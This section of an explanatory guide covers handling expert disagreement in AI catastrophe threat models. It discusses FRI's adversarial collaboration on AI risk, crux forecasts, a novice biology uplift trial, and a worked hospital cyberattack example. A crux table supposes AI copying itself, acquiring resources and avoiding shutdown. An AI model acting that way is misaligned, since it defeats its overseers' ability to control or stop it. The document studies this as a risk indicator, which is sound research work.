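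Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues would like to adapt such methods, but models of AI catastrophes have no track record from which to calculate the weights. A small team should probably just show each model's results side by side.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Sometimes the people who hold the rival view have already heard the argument and still reject it. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would change either side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023.

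It followed a larger tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, discussed threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had changed the other's views much after four months, even with incentives to share their best arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a participant who thought the effort was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on the main cruxes.

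The second project did focus on cruxes. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas for crux questions. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these questions and about an hour on each of four.

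The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions may have contributed little even to these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

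In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain their disagreement. The sceptics thought everyone would die only if many things went wrong, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for people to survive.

For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe if it happened. These are some of the medians:

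| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
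| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The first event was one of the best cruxes. It would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, while the concerned group would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

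That figure is partly a result of arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that evidence can't change people's minds. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who says 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever saying 1%. The sceptics might still update a great deal if they saw evidence they now consider unlikely.

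Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Such a change may be a good reason to update, but it doesn't show which facts would persuade those people. Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. For example, the median person in each group would not have changed their estimate at all if US growth sped up or if the US required AI systems to be tested before release.

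The answer to a question can even widen a disagreement. The researchers asked participants about the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said this would make catastrophe more likely and eight said less likely, because some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI and others saw it as a sign that people could control AI. The hospital team should ask its members which way an observation would shift their views before calling it a crux.

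The project did more to locate the disagreement than to reduce it. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, and the sceptics expected most of it later. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and about extinction specifically.

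The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what most experts would do. It also had no comparison group that skipped the discussions. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. The estimates of what people would believe after an event may also be unreliable. One question asked about AI causing two deadly disasters of increasing size. When the concerned group spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes, its median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened fell from 37% to 17%.

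The study also cannot show which side is right. FRI later checked 38 short-term predictions from the original tournament and found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and specialists have mostly agreed in FRI's later work on AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. Those questions are closer to the hospital case than the question of extinction by 2100 is, so a threat-modelling team may have an easier task.

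Researchers in other fields also seldom win each other over. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned where its theory did and didn't hold.

Opponents may also agree on a test because neither side's position depends on the result. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that a test may concern only peripheral parts of the theories if they all make predictions about it. The hospital team could make this mistake by agreeing to count phishing emails when nobody's estimate depends on the number.

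### Testing one arrow at a time

Researchers can test single arrows in a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, even though they can't check the whole model against past events the way an insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation.

Many threat models of biological weapons contain an arrow from AI assistance to novices completing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Hong and colleagues tested something close to this arrow in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

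A team whose threat model relied on large uplift for novices should lower its estimate for the AI models tested, but not to zero. A trial with about 75 people in each group would find a significant difference less than a third of the time even if AI raised the success rate from 20% to 30%. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, other steps in an attack, or newer AI models, so the team should record which models were tested and look for a repeat of the trial.

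The hospital team could test its own disputed arrow. Suppose two of the six members think the agent has no effect on containment. They believe the defenders' success depends on how the supplier has divided its network, so they put the chance of failure at 10% with or without the agent. The other four put it at 50% with the agent. Security testers could run 20 exercises on a copy of the network, using the agent each time, and count how often the defenders fail to shut them out within three days.

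If the defenders fail four times, that result is about 19 times as likely on the minority's estimate as on the majority's. Five failures would still favour the minority, but only by two to one, and six would favour the majority by about four to one. Everyone should write down these cut-offs before the first exercise, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why the result doesn't count. Some of those reasons may be good, such as that defenders who know about an exercise are more alert than usual, so the team should discuss them beforehand too.

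### Checking against incidents

Real incidents avoid the artificiality of an exercise, but they provide very little evidence about rare losses. The chance of ten years without such a loss is 81% if the yearly risk is 2.05%, and 98% if the risk is a tenth of that. Ten years without a loss would therefore barely help the team choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

Earlier steps in the pathway happen more often and provide a better check. The hospital model implies a 22.5% chance of an intrusion in any year. Suppose the team can follow 40 suppliers, each with the same probabilities. It should expect an average of nine intrusions a year, but the model predicts about 16 if criminals have the agent and about two if they don't. A team that compares only averages would miss that nine intrusions would count against the model, because that number is unlikely in either case.

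Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that sources often differ on how much damage an attack did. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. As AI spreads into ordinary work, attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find, and analysts will lose the baseline they need to measure uplift. Experiments that compare people with and without AI may then be the only way to measure it.

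### Recording dissent

If nobody can run the exercises before the regulator has to decide, the team should report both views:

| | Four members | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Includes the arrow from A to C | Leaves it out |
| Main reason | Intruders with an agent move faster than defenders can respond | Containment depends on how the supplier has divided its network |
| Chance that containment fails, with the agent | 50% | 10% |
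| Yearly risk | 2.05% | 0.45% |
| What would change their minds | Five failures or fewer in 20 exercises | Six failures or more |

The six estimates average about 1.5%, a figure none of the members believes. Reporting only this average would also hide that the two views fall on opposite sides of a 1% limit.

The last row matters most because it turns the disagreement into something the team can look up later. The team should enter that row in the assumption register and assign an owner to watch for the result. A member who can't think of any observation that would change their mind should say so, and readers can take that into account.

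Recording the kind of disagreement also helps. *Why They Disagree*, a study of interviews about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the hospital team, members who define "contain" differently should rewrite the box, which often splits it into smaller claims. They can settle a factual dispute about the network by calling the supplier, and a causal one by running an experiment. An experiment can't settle a moral disagreement, such as whether a cancelled operation should count for more than its cost in dollars, so the team should leave that choice to whoever asked the question.

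Some members may have no view to record. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a single number would hide how little anyone knows about those three sides. Similarly, a member who can't tell whether the arrow from A to C exists should report a range from 0.45% to 2.05%, because a single number in the middle would suggest confidence that the answer is there.

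### When to press for agreement

There are good reasons to want a single answer. A minister can't easily act on two diagrams, and a company that wants to release its agent will quote the lower of two risk estimates. A view many people endorse also carries more authority than one expert's estimate.

But the pressure to agree can distort the result. Some workshop participants were drawn to the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models into one assessment. Jackson and colleagues point out that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have similar reasons to push for low figures. In SaferAI's pilot, the two discussion groups each moved towards agreement, but on very different numbers.

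People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the risk. One of the FRI sceptics thought that policymakers should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". The hospital team can test for this by calculating how much each measure lowers the risk under each diagram. With the arrow from A to C, a second supplier lowers the yearly risk by about 1.0 percentage points and withholding the agent by 0.2. Without the arrow, the reductions are about 0.2 and 0.04. The second supplier lowers the risk more in both cases, so all six members can recommend it to the ministry without changing their estimates.

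The team can't give the regulator unanimous advice, because one diagram puts the risk above the limit and the other puts it below. The members might agree on a compromise figure at another meeting, but they still wouldn't know how well the defenders perform. If the exercises would take a month, the regulator may do better to wait for them. If it can't wait, it has to decide which mistake would be worse, and the team can help by reporting how many members hold each view and why.
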